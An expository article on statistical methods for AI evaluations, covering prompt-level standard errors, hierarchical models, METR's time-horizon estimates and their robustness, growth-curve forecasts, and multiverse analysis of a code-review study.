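An evaluator who ran 40 prompts ten times each and treated the 400 replies as independent would report a standard error of 0.98 points, when the correct figure is 2.73. Running 100 prompts a thousand times each is less informative than running 400 prompts once each.

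The split between the two terms differs from test to test, even when average scores are similar. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which AI systems averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the systems' scores were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question, so repeated runs are more useful there.

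The same formula applies when evaluators produce many prompts from a few originals, for example by rewriting 40 harmful requests in ten ways each. Here n is the number of originals and m the number of versions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

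The effect of such grouping depends on how similar the prompts in a group are. About three-quarters of the variance in Qiu's mathematics problems lay between templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, a median of 3.4% lay between repositories. Evaluators can't learn this share from a test that uses only one or two sources, but Qiu found that the results of a few earlier AI systems were enough to predict it for a typical new system.

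### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for hierarchical models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that groups repeated runs by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. It estimates all levels at once through partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and further when the group has little data.

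In a simplified example of pooling, an AI system fails on 3 of 20 prompts about weapons, a rate of 15%. Results on the other topics suggest that topic rates cluster around 4%, tightly enough for this information to count about as much as 2 failures in 50 extra prompts. The pooled estimate for weapons is then (3 + 2) / (20 + 50), or 7.1%. With 30 failures in 200 prompts, the raw rate would still be 15%, but the pooled estimate would be 12.8%. In a full hierarchical model, evaluators estimate the figure of 50 from the spread between topics.

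Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on three problems. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The conventional 95% interval for coding would be almost the same, about 44% to 50%. With more than a thousand questions per domain, the hierarchical model adds little to the separate estimates. They warn that conventional standard errors are narrower than their intervals and may lead to overconfidence, but one standard error is always narrower than a 95% interval.

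Its advantages are clearer when data are scarce or grouped. Another of the three problems used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task for each system and setting. On most tasks the agents either always passed or always failed. A binomial model that left out this variation between tasks fitted poorly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better. The two models can be validly compared because both describe the same attempts.

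Bowyer and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations with grouped questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times as stable as the bootstrap estimates when the amount of data changed.

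Researchers can also test whether a design choice matters by including it as a variable in a hierarchical model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used HiBayES to analyse cybersecurity tests of two AI systems. Changing the agent's instructions had no significant effect, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect of any variable.

### Choosing among wordings

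Evaluators can word the same request in many ways. Keeping only the best result from several wordings biases the failure rate downward, like any other selection among specifications. Using all the wordings avoids this bias and reduces noise. Suppose wordings shift the failure rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and evaluators run 400 different prompts once each, with the 0.98-point standard error from the table. If all 400 prompts use one wording, uncertainty about that wording raises the standard error to 1.8 points, and even 4,000 prompts would only reduce it to 1.5. Spreading the original 400 prompts across five wordings reduces it to 1.2.

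Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI systems by people's votes between pairs of replies. Messing replaced the voters with AI judges and estimated how far a developer could raise its rating by entering 27 variants and publishing only the best. The gain was 56 rating points with one judge and one wording of its instructions, and 32 points with three judges and five wordings.

Studies differ on how much wording matters. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos, extra spaces, irrelevant characters and personas, and had an AI system paraphrase the questions. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of AI systems in 63% of cases, and the alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in a system's results. That seems hard to reconcile with Messing's 2.7%.

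Much of the gap arises because the studies split different variances. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual answers. If a typo makes one answer wrong and another right, both changes add to that variance. Messing split the variance of the overall score, where such changes mostly cancel out and only a shift across many questions remains. Romanou and colleagues also ran each altered question only once, so their figure, which they describe as an upper bound, includes ordinary variation between runs. That variation can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which analysed 12,000 outputs on one creative task, repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance.

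The scoring method can also exaggerate the effect of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven AI systems with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when the system phrased them differently. Scores varied much less across templates when an AI judge marked the answers.

### Which population the prompts stand for

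A hierarchical model estimates the mean of a population, but the evaluators have to decide which population that is. For 100 prompts with four runs each, the standard error was 1.77 points when the prompts were treated as a sample from a larger population. If the evaluators only want the failure rate on those 100 prompts, which NIST would call benchmark accuracy, the variation between prompts no longer matters and the same replies give a standard error of 0.49 points.

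The weight on each topic is also a choice. Suppose an AI system fails on 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% of prompts in four topics. With equal weights, its failure rate is 4%. If those topics make up 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of users' harmful requests, weighting them by these shares gives a rate just under 2%. Testing more prompts cannot settle which figure to report, because the system's replies don't show how often users ask about each topic.

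In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues give coding and reasoning equal weight when they calculate overall performance. This puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy at around 66%, midway between its results in the two areas. Counting every question equally would give about 78%, which they regard as an overestimate caused by the larger number of reasoning questions. Their figure is right if coding and reasoning matter equally, but 78% is right for a population with that mix of questions. The same issue arises with tasks, including those that the evaluation group METR uses to measure AI agents.

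The population of wordings to sample from depends on whose prompts the evaluators want to represent. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, while the worst change to individual words, such as a typo, lowered it by 6.5. Typos belong in the population if the estimate is meant to cover ordinary users, who make them.

Attackers can keep trying until a wording works. To measure that threat, evaluators need to estimate the chance of at least one success within a stated number of attempts, not the mean over wordings. The same is true of the attack that drew 392 responses to each request.

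## The curve and the tasks behind METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long humans take to complete tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time. The tasks are a sample from a population, as prompts are in a safety test. METR also has to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and several curves are defensible. An analyst can average over the curves because they are rival descriptions of the same attempts, but changing the set of tasks can change the quantity being estimated.

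### From attempts to hours

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do timed attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If a task has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Most published figures use the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

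METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task of human length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable, after giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Solving the same equation for a success rate of 80% gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

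Two agents with the same 12-hour horizon can have quite different curves:

| Human time | Success rate, slope 0.6 | Success rate, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is 71 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and three hours if the slope is 1. The flatter curve is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest METR had measured for any AI system by March 2026.

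A model's success rate on a task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI systems on an updated suite with longer tasks. METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of those tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. But most human times in the new suite are estimates,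 so the new figures depend even more on judgements about how long a task would take a person.

### How easy tasks affect a 12-hour horizon

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve too flat. METR published a note that month by Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which explains the correction and then tests other choices. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. (METR's notes get less review than its other research and don't necessarily reflect the views of the whole organisation, as the heading of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) explains.)

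Flatter curves give strong systems longer time horizons because these systems pass most of the suite. Their 50% point lies near the longest tasks, where little data constrains the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, it should fail about once in 50. A single careless failure is therefore much less likely under the steeper curve, so it moves the fit towards the flatter one.

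Barry demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that every task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A measure of ability should not fall when performance improves, so this is a good reason to try other curves.

Barry tried about ten alternative ways of estimating the time horizon. One gave all AI systems the same slope. Another multiplied every success probability by 0.995, to allow for careless failures on tasks of any length. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that falls more slowly, minimised squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, or took a rolling average of success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable choices, and the 80%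 horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other AI systems varied less.

Barry compared the curves by removing one family of tasks at a time from an AI system's record, refitting the curve, and checking its predictions for the missing family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because a near-copy of the missing task could remain in the data. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both of Barry's measures. Estimating a separate slope for every system apparently adds more noise than information. The shared slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8.4 hours instead of 12.

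### Stacking, for when no curve is true

An analyst could now switch to the shared slope or average over the curves. But the weights in Bayesian model averaging assume that one of the candidate models is true, and none of these is. Nothing requires an agent's success rate to follow a logistic curve, or any other simple curve, as a function of how long tasks take humans.

METR's likelihood also treats repeated attempts at a task as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using 26 AI systems. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Eight attempts with the same outcome therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent results, but a marginal likelihood that assumes independence gives them the same weight. In the extreme case,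 where repeats add no information, using eight attempts per task would make data that favour one curve by 10 to 1 appear to favour it by 10⁸ to 1.

Even with a better likelihood, if every candidate is false, nearly all the Bayesian weight usually goes to the least wrong one as data accumulate, although a mixture might predict better.

Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that make the combination predict held-out data best. The analyst fits each candidate without outcome i, notes the probability p_k(y_i) that candidate k gives to that outcome, and finds the weights w_k that maximise

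Σ log Σ w_k p_k(y_i)

The outer sum runs over the held-out outcomes and the inner one over the candidates. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

Suppose we have 200 held-out attempts and two curves. On 110 of the attempts, curve A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and curve B gives it 0.3. On the other 90, the figures are reversed. If we treat these probabilities as fixed predictions, the data favour A over B by 3¹¹⁰ / 3⁹⁰ = 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and Bayesian model averaging would give B almost no weight. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. The combination gives the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for A alone.

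Stacking also suits METR's problem because it requires only a predicted success rate for each task. Some of Barry's alternatives, such as the rolling average, predict these rates but have no likelihood, and therefore no marginal likelihood. The analyst would have to hold out whole task families, as Barry did.

The weights would still reflect how well each curve predicts results across the whole suite, where most tasks are far shorter than 12 hours. A curve could get a high weight by predicting ten-minute tasks well and still give the wrong horizon. Nguyen and Fithian use a score that avoids this problem because it depends only on the horizon. For the 50% horizon, it counts the failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and the successes on longer ones. They found the score noisy at any single success rate, so they averaged it over nearby rates.

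An analyst can average either the horizons or the curves, a choice similar to the one for calibration errors. Suppose one curve has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and another has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. With equal weights, the horizons average 10 hours, but the average of the two curves crosses 50% at 9 hours 19 minutes, because at 10 hours the steeper curve is further below 50% than the flatter one is above it. Averaging the curves is more natural, since predictions about attempts come from the curves.

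### Private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so developers could have trained on them by accident or on purpose. Barry refitted the logistic curve using only the private tasks. For most AI systems, the 50% horizon changed by at most 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks about optimisation. The suite contains five of these tasks, all public.

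On four of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is very good at optimisation, and that a few tasks can greatly change a time horizon.

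Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the estimand helps to explain what changed. Let D be the population of tasks, and let p(t) be an AI system's average success rate on tasks from D that take a person time t. The time horizon for a success rate q is

th_q = p⁻¹(q)

which is the human time at which the average success rate equals q. The definition mentions no logistic curve, so every curve fitted to the same tasks is an attempt to estimate the same th_q. But it does mention D. Removing every RE-Bench task removes a whole kind of work from the population, and 7 hours 11 minutes is an estimate for what remains.

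### Noisy human times

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest when its time is overestimated. This would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest AI systems.

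Barry adjusted for the noise with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". This method adds more noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. If doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by 56%, removing the noise should divide it by 1.56, a reduction of 36%, which is the adjustment for Claude Opus 4.6 with the ordinary logistic curve.

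| Curve | All tasks, unadjusted | All tasks, adjusted | Private tasks, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Equal-weight average | about 10.7 h | 7 h 20 min | 5 h 20 min |

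Averaging within a column is valid because the four curves describe the same attempts and estimate the same horizon. After the adjustment, the weights make little difference, since any weighted average for all tasks lies between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The average also adds very little uncertainty. METR's 95% intervals, which come from resampling families, tasks and attempts, often extend a factor of 2 in each direction. Adding the spread between the four adjusted curves would increase that factor to about 2.02, or about 2.1 for the unadjusted curves. The sample of tasks matters far more than the choice among these curves, as Barry also thinks.

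The four adjusted figures agree closely, but they all depend on the same assumptions about noise, so their agreement does not make 7 hours 20 minutes reliable. Barry warns readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers. In the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

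Averaging across the two task sets would give 6 hours 20 minutes, which is not the horizon for either population. Averaging would be wrong even if both sets are meant to represent the same wider population of software tasks and the public ones are merely suspect. If Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks, the right response would be to drop them rather than halve their influence. If it hadn't, the two figures describe different mixes of work, and readers should see both.

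The task mix matters even more outside METR's suite. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI about real-world tasks to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, a gap too large to close by averaging over curves.

### A curve that was not on the list

Barry concluded that reasonable modelling choices generally keep horizons inside METR's wide confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian later found a modelling choice that predicts better and moves the horizon outside those intervals for some AI systems.

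Nguyen and Fithian started from the logistic curve with a shared slope, which did best in Barry's test. That curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 AI systems share the same spline.

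The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a typical 20-minute task in the suite is not much harder for an AI system than a typical 3-minute one. An agent that improves slightly can therefore raise its horizon from 4 minutes to 15, which looks impressive on METR's chart.

To test the spline, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They judged the predictions on 12 metrics, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared spline beat the straight line on all 12. A second model, which adds random differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, also beat the straight line on all 12. The metrics overlap heavily, so these results are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be, and for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish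 from noise.

The gains were largest for AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline nearly coincide. Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Barry's conclusion holds for the systems that matter most today, but not for the whole chart.

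Barry had tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each AI system, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is why the splines did not do better. Barry's list of models included a straight line shared by all systems and separate bent curves for each system, but no shared bent curve. An analyst who averaged over the whole list in March 2026, with Bayesian or stacking weights, could not have given any weight to the missing model. The between-model variance measures disagreement among the listed candidates, so it can be small when they share a mistake.

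Other assumptions can be missing in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it computes human times. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's noise adjustment lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. If the two corrections multiplied, a 12-hour horizon would become about 10 or 11 hours, close to the original. An average over the four adjusted curves includes only the correction that lowers the horizon.

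### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the attempts with a Bayesian model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. This gives an 80% horizon two possible meanings. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of that length.

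Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, on which an agent succeeds 99%, 80% and 25% of the time. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour. But it succeeds on only 68% of one-hour tasks overall, so its marginal 80% horizon is shorter. In Moss's model the two horizons are equal at 50%, because easy and hard tasks balance out.

Moss argued that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates performance at an 80% success rate by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

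A METR researcher replied that METR's method comes closer to estimating the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, so hard tasks lower the curve. In the example, the curve would be fitted to one-hour tasks with a 68% success rate, not 80%. Moss withdrew the claim that METR estimates the typical horizon, but still doubted that it captures the marginal one. The METR researcher has the better argument if the logistic curve has roughly the right shape, because a regression of success on task length estimates average success at each length.

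A large disagreement remains about the marginal horizon itself. For the latest AI system in the data, the METR researcher read Moss's results as about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR suggested that this was because Moss used one figure for how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length, and that figure included errors in the human times that researchers had only estimated. The statistician's own Bayesian model treated the tasks with estimated times separately and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

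Nguyen and Fithian's definition averages over tasks, so it corresponds to the marginal horizon. The 42-minute and 5-minute figures both estimate that horizon, and an analyst could average over the models behind them. The average should exclude the 110-minute figure, which estimates a different quantity.

### Four growth curves and one past

The growth rate of time horizons, which many readers care about more than any single horizon, is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) likewise got a long-run doubling time of 196 days both with its original suite and after replacing most of the estimates with ones from Time Horizon 1.1.

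Forecasts also depend on whether the growth rate will stay the same. Moss fitted four growth curves to the same attempts. In the exponential curve, the doubling time is constant. The quadratic curve speeds up, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, which Moss treats as an equally good fit. Their average forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart:

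| Growth curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Averaging these forecasts is coherent because all four curves use the same data and predict the same event, but choosing the weights is difficult. Moss says of the choice between curves, "Your priors rule here." Without the saturating curve, equal weights give an average date of December 2030 for the 125-year horizon. Putting 80% on the exponential curve and 10% on each of the other two moves the average to January 2032, while putting 10% on the exponential and 45% on each of the others moves it to June 2030.

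The saturating curve almost never reaches the 125-year horizon, so it can't contribute to an average date. The forecaster has to average the probability of reaching that horizon by a given date instead. If the saturating curve gets a quarter of the weight, the chance of ever reaching the horizon can be little more than 75%, and that limit comes almost entirely from the prior.

Stacking would not solve this. Moss's held-out scores measure how well each curve predicts attempts by AI systems from the period it was fitted to, where the four curves nearly agree. A harder test would hold out the newest systems and predict their results from those of older systems, but only a few new systems are available at any time.

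New measurements will eventually distinguish between the curves. Using the exponential curve, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, just below that interval. This may be a sign of acceleration, but they used a different set of tasks.

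## A study run 3,072 ways and reported without averaging

Forecasters who average growth curves must choose weights that the data barely constrain. Multiverse analysis avoids weights by running every defensible specification and reporting all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it for choices in data processing, such as where to split a variable into groups or which data points to exclude. Gringras's 384 specifications were a multiverse, and a larger one from software engineering produced a headline figure that is easy to misread.

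### The original study and its variants

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reanalysed a 2020 study that Cassee co-wrote. The 2020 study covered 685 open-source projects that had adopted continuous integration, a practice in which software automatically builds and tests each change to the code. Cassee and colleagues fitted one trend to the year before adoption and another to the year after. They found that reviewers were writing fewer comments a year after adoption, while the number of changes made during a review had not shifted, and concluded that developers were doing the same work with less discussion.

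The study had four outcomes, two for comments and two for changes, and fitted a separate statistical model to each. Three variables in each model described the pattern over time, so the study had 12 findings to reproduce. Cassee and Feldt varied these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of time periods | 12, 18, 24, 36 |
| Length of a period | 7, 15, 30, 45 days |
| Days left out before and after adoption | 3.5 and 3.5, 15 and 15, 0 and 7, 0 and 15 |
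| Scale | original, natural logarithm, base-10 logarithm |
| Summary of each period | mean, median |
| Rounding | none, 10 digits, 5 digits |
| Limit on overlap between control variables | 2.5, 5 |
| Fitting method | restricted or ordinary maximum likelihood |

The paper reports 3,072 specifications, but the options in the table give 4,608 combinations. The total would be 3,072 if either the scale or the rounding had two options instead of three.

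Only six specifications, or 0.2%, reproduced all 12 findings. The rest were split roughly equally among those with a missing effect, those with an "opposite" result, and those in which a statistical model could not be fitted.

### How the groups were defined

The definition of an opposite result may make the disagreement look worse than it is. A result counted as opposite if an effect changed direction or became significant where the original study had found none. Most of the opposite results concerned the number of changes, for which the original study had reported no effect, so many of them may be new effects rather than reversals.

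The study also scored each specification by the worst of its four outcomes. If three models reproduced the original and the fourth could not be fitted, the specification counted as a failed fit. The two comment outcomes each matched the original in about 20% of specifications. Four independent outcomes that each matched 20% of the time would all match in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of specifications, or about five in 3,072. Much of the drop to 0.2% therefore comes from requiring all four outcomes to match.

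Cassee and Feldt compared only the direction and significance of effects, not their size. Suppose two specifications both estimate an effect of −0.20, with standard errors of 0.100 and 0.105. Their p-values are 0.046 and 0.057, so only the first is significant at the 5% level, and they fall into different groups despite having the same estimate. Even rounding the data differently changed a specification's group in 2% of comparisons.

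Counting failed fits is still useful. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that researchers often switch settings when a complex model fails to run and rarely mention the switch in the published paper. An average would also hide the failure, because a failed fit has no estimate to include.

### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows all the estimates from a multiverse analysis in one chart. The upper part plots them from lowest to highest. Below it, a row for each choice marks the option used for each estimate. If one option's marks cluster at one end, that choice probably affects the result.

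Cassee and Feldt plotted the number of reproduced findings instead of the estimates. The two fitting methods were spread about evenly across the plot, but the period lengths were not. No specification with seven-day periods reproduced more than six findings, and all six specifications that reproduced every finding used 45-day periods. Changing only the period length changed the overall result in 86.3% of comparisons. Yet none of the 14 published studies of this type that they reviewed justified its period length.

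The full matches are puzzling because the original study used 30-day periods, and rerunning it with its own settings should reproduce its findings. The rebuilt analysis may therefore differ from the original in some way that is not on the list of choices. If so, the 0.2% partly reflects that difference.

A curve can also support a finding. Linde and colleagues reran a study that had found that news outlets write more about China in countries that import more from it. All 144 of their specifications gave a positive estimate, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on which one was chosen. Most of the 95% intervals excluded zero.

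The share of specifications that agree, 0.2%, is harder to interpret, and it is not the probability that the original conclusion is true. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses the "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result for the one most likely to be correct. Specifications may not be equally plausible, and many are near-copies of one another. The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. By that standard, the six matches show that the original conclusion is possible, but it depends on the analyst's choices, because the other 3,066 specifications don't reproduce it.

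### Equal counting is a weighting

The share also depends on which options the analysts listed. All six full matches used 45-day periods and left out 15 days after adoption. If the analysts had listed only those options, the share would have been 6 in 384, or 1.6%, eight times as high with the same data.

Counting every specification once gives each of the 3,072 a weight of 1/3,072. In the averaging formula, this is a uniform prior that no data can update. It also sets some weights unintentionally. For example, base-10 logarithms are natural logarithms multiplied by 0.434, and this rescaling doesn't change the direction or significance of an effect in a linear model, so including both gives essentially the same analysis double weight.

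The weights on the time window are stranger. Twelve seven-day periods cover 84 days, or six weeks on each side of adoption, while 36 periods of 45 days cover almost four and a half years. The original finding was about the effect a year after adoption. Only 5 of the 16 combinations of number and length cover as much time as the original study did, so equal counting gives 69% of the weight to windows that end too early to show that effect.

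Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, define a multiverse as the set of all combinations of options, which they believe is the first formal definition. They note that the options are often not equally plausible, and their method for measuring the importance of each choice accepts unequal probabilities. An analyst who uses unequal probabilities has to defend them, as in Bayesian model averaging, but readers can at least see what they are.

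### Choices that are not interchangeable

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that analysts should sort their choices into three types before combining them. In a Type E choice, analysts have good reason to expect the options to be equivalent, so the options belong in the same multiverse. In a Type N choice, they have good reason to think the options are not equivalent, because one may measure the concept better, estimate a different effect or give a more precise answer. The analyst should then use the better-justified option or analyse the others separately. If it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent, the choice is Type U, and the analyst should also explore the options separately because one may be right and the other wrong.

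They demonstrate the danger with simulated data on 300 people. In the simulation, inflammation has a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of estimates were significant. Anyone who treated the median as a robust summary would have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

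Much of the damage came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because their tiredness must have some cause. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative association that offsets the true positive one. After sorting the choices for a researcher who doesn't know whether fatigue causes depression or results from it, Del Giudice and Gangestad were left with two separate multiverses of six specifications each, one that included fatigue and one that excluded it.

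Their framework would class the code-review study's fitting method and rounding as Type E, since neither should matter much with this many projects. The length of the time window is Type N, because a six-week window and a one-year window estimate different effects. The choice between mean and median is also Type N, because a few very long discussions can raise the mean number of comments without affecting the median. Varying the period length is easier to defend when the window stays the same. Twelve periods of 45 days, 18 of 30 days and 36 of 15 days all cover 540 days, although shorter periods contain fewer reviews and give noisier data.

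The number of days left out around adoption is Type U because nobody knows how long the disruption lasts. The limit on overlapping control variables is also Type U, because it removes variables that correlate with one another whether or not they confound the effect.

An analyst who kept the original's 24 thirty-day periods and logged means would have eight combinations of the two uncertain choices. Each combination would have a small multiverse of six specifications, one for each pairing of the three rounding options with the two fitting methods. That makes 48 specifications instead of 3,072, and disagreement among them would be much easier to interpret.

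The sorting itself is open to dispute. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common in social science, and warn that researchers could classify options as equivalent or not depending on which results they like. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer this kind of objection by requiring researchers to publish their reasons for each classification. A list of options is easier to criticise when it includes the reasons.

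Sorting can also change a study's conclusion. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) reports that Auspurg reanalyzed a prominent multiverse study and found that it had greatly overstated the uncertainty because it included unjustified specifications. According to Rohrer and colleagues, much of the variation came from specifications that became unjustified once Auspurg fixed the estimand.

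### Instability or uncertainty

Sociologists have argued about whether variation across specifications counts as uncertainty. Young and Holsteen (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and Robustness*, proposed estimating an effect under every combination of plausible control variables and other modelling choices, then showing where the preferred estimate falls in the resulting distribution. Their method gives every model equal weight.

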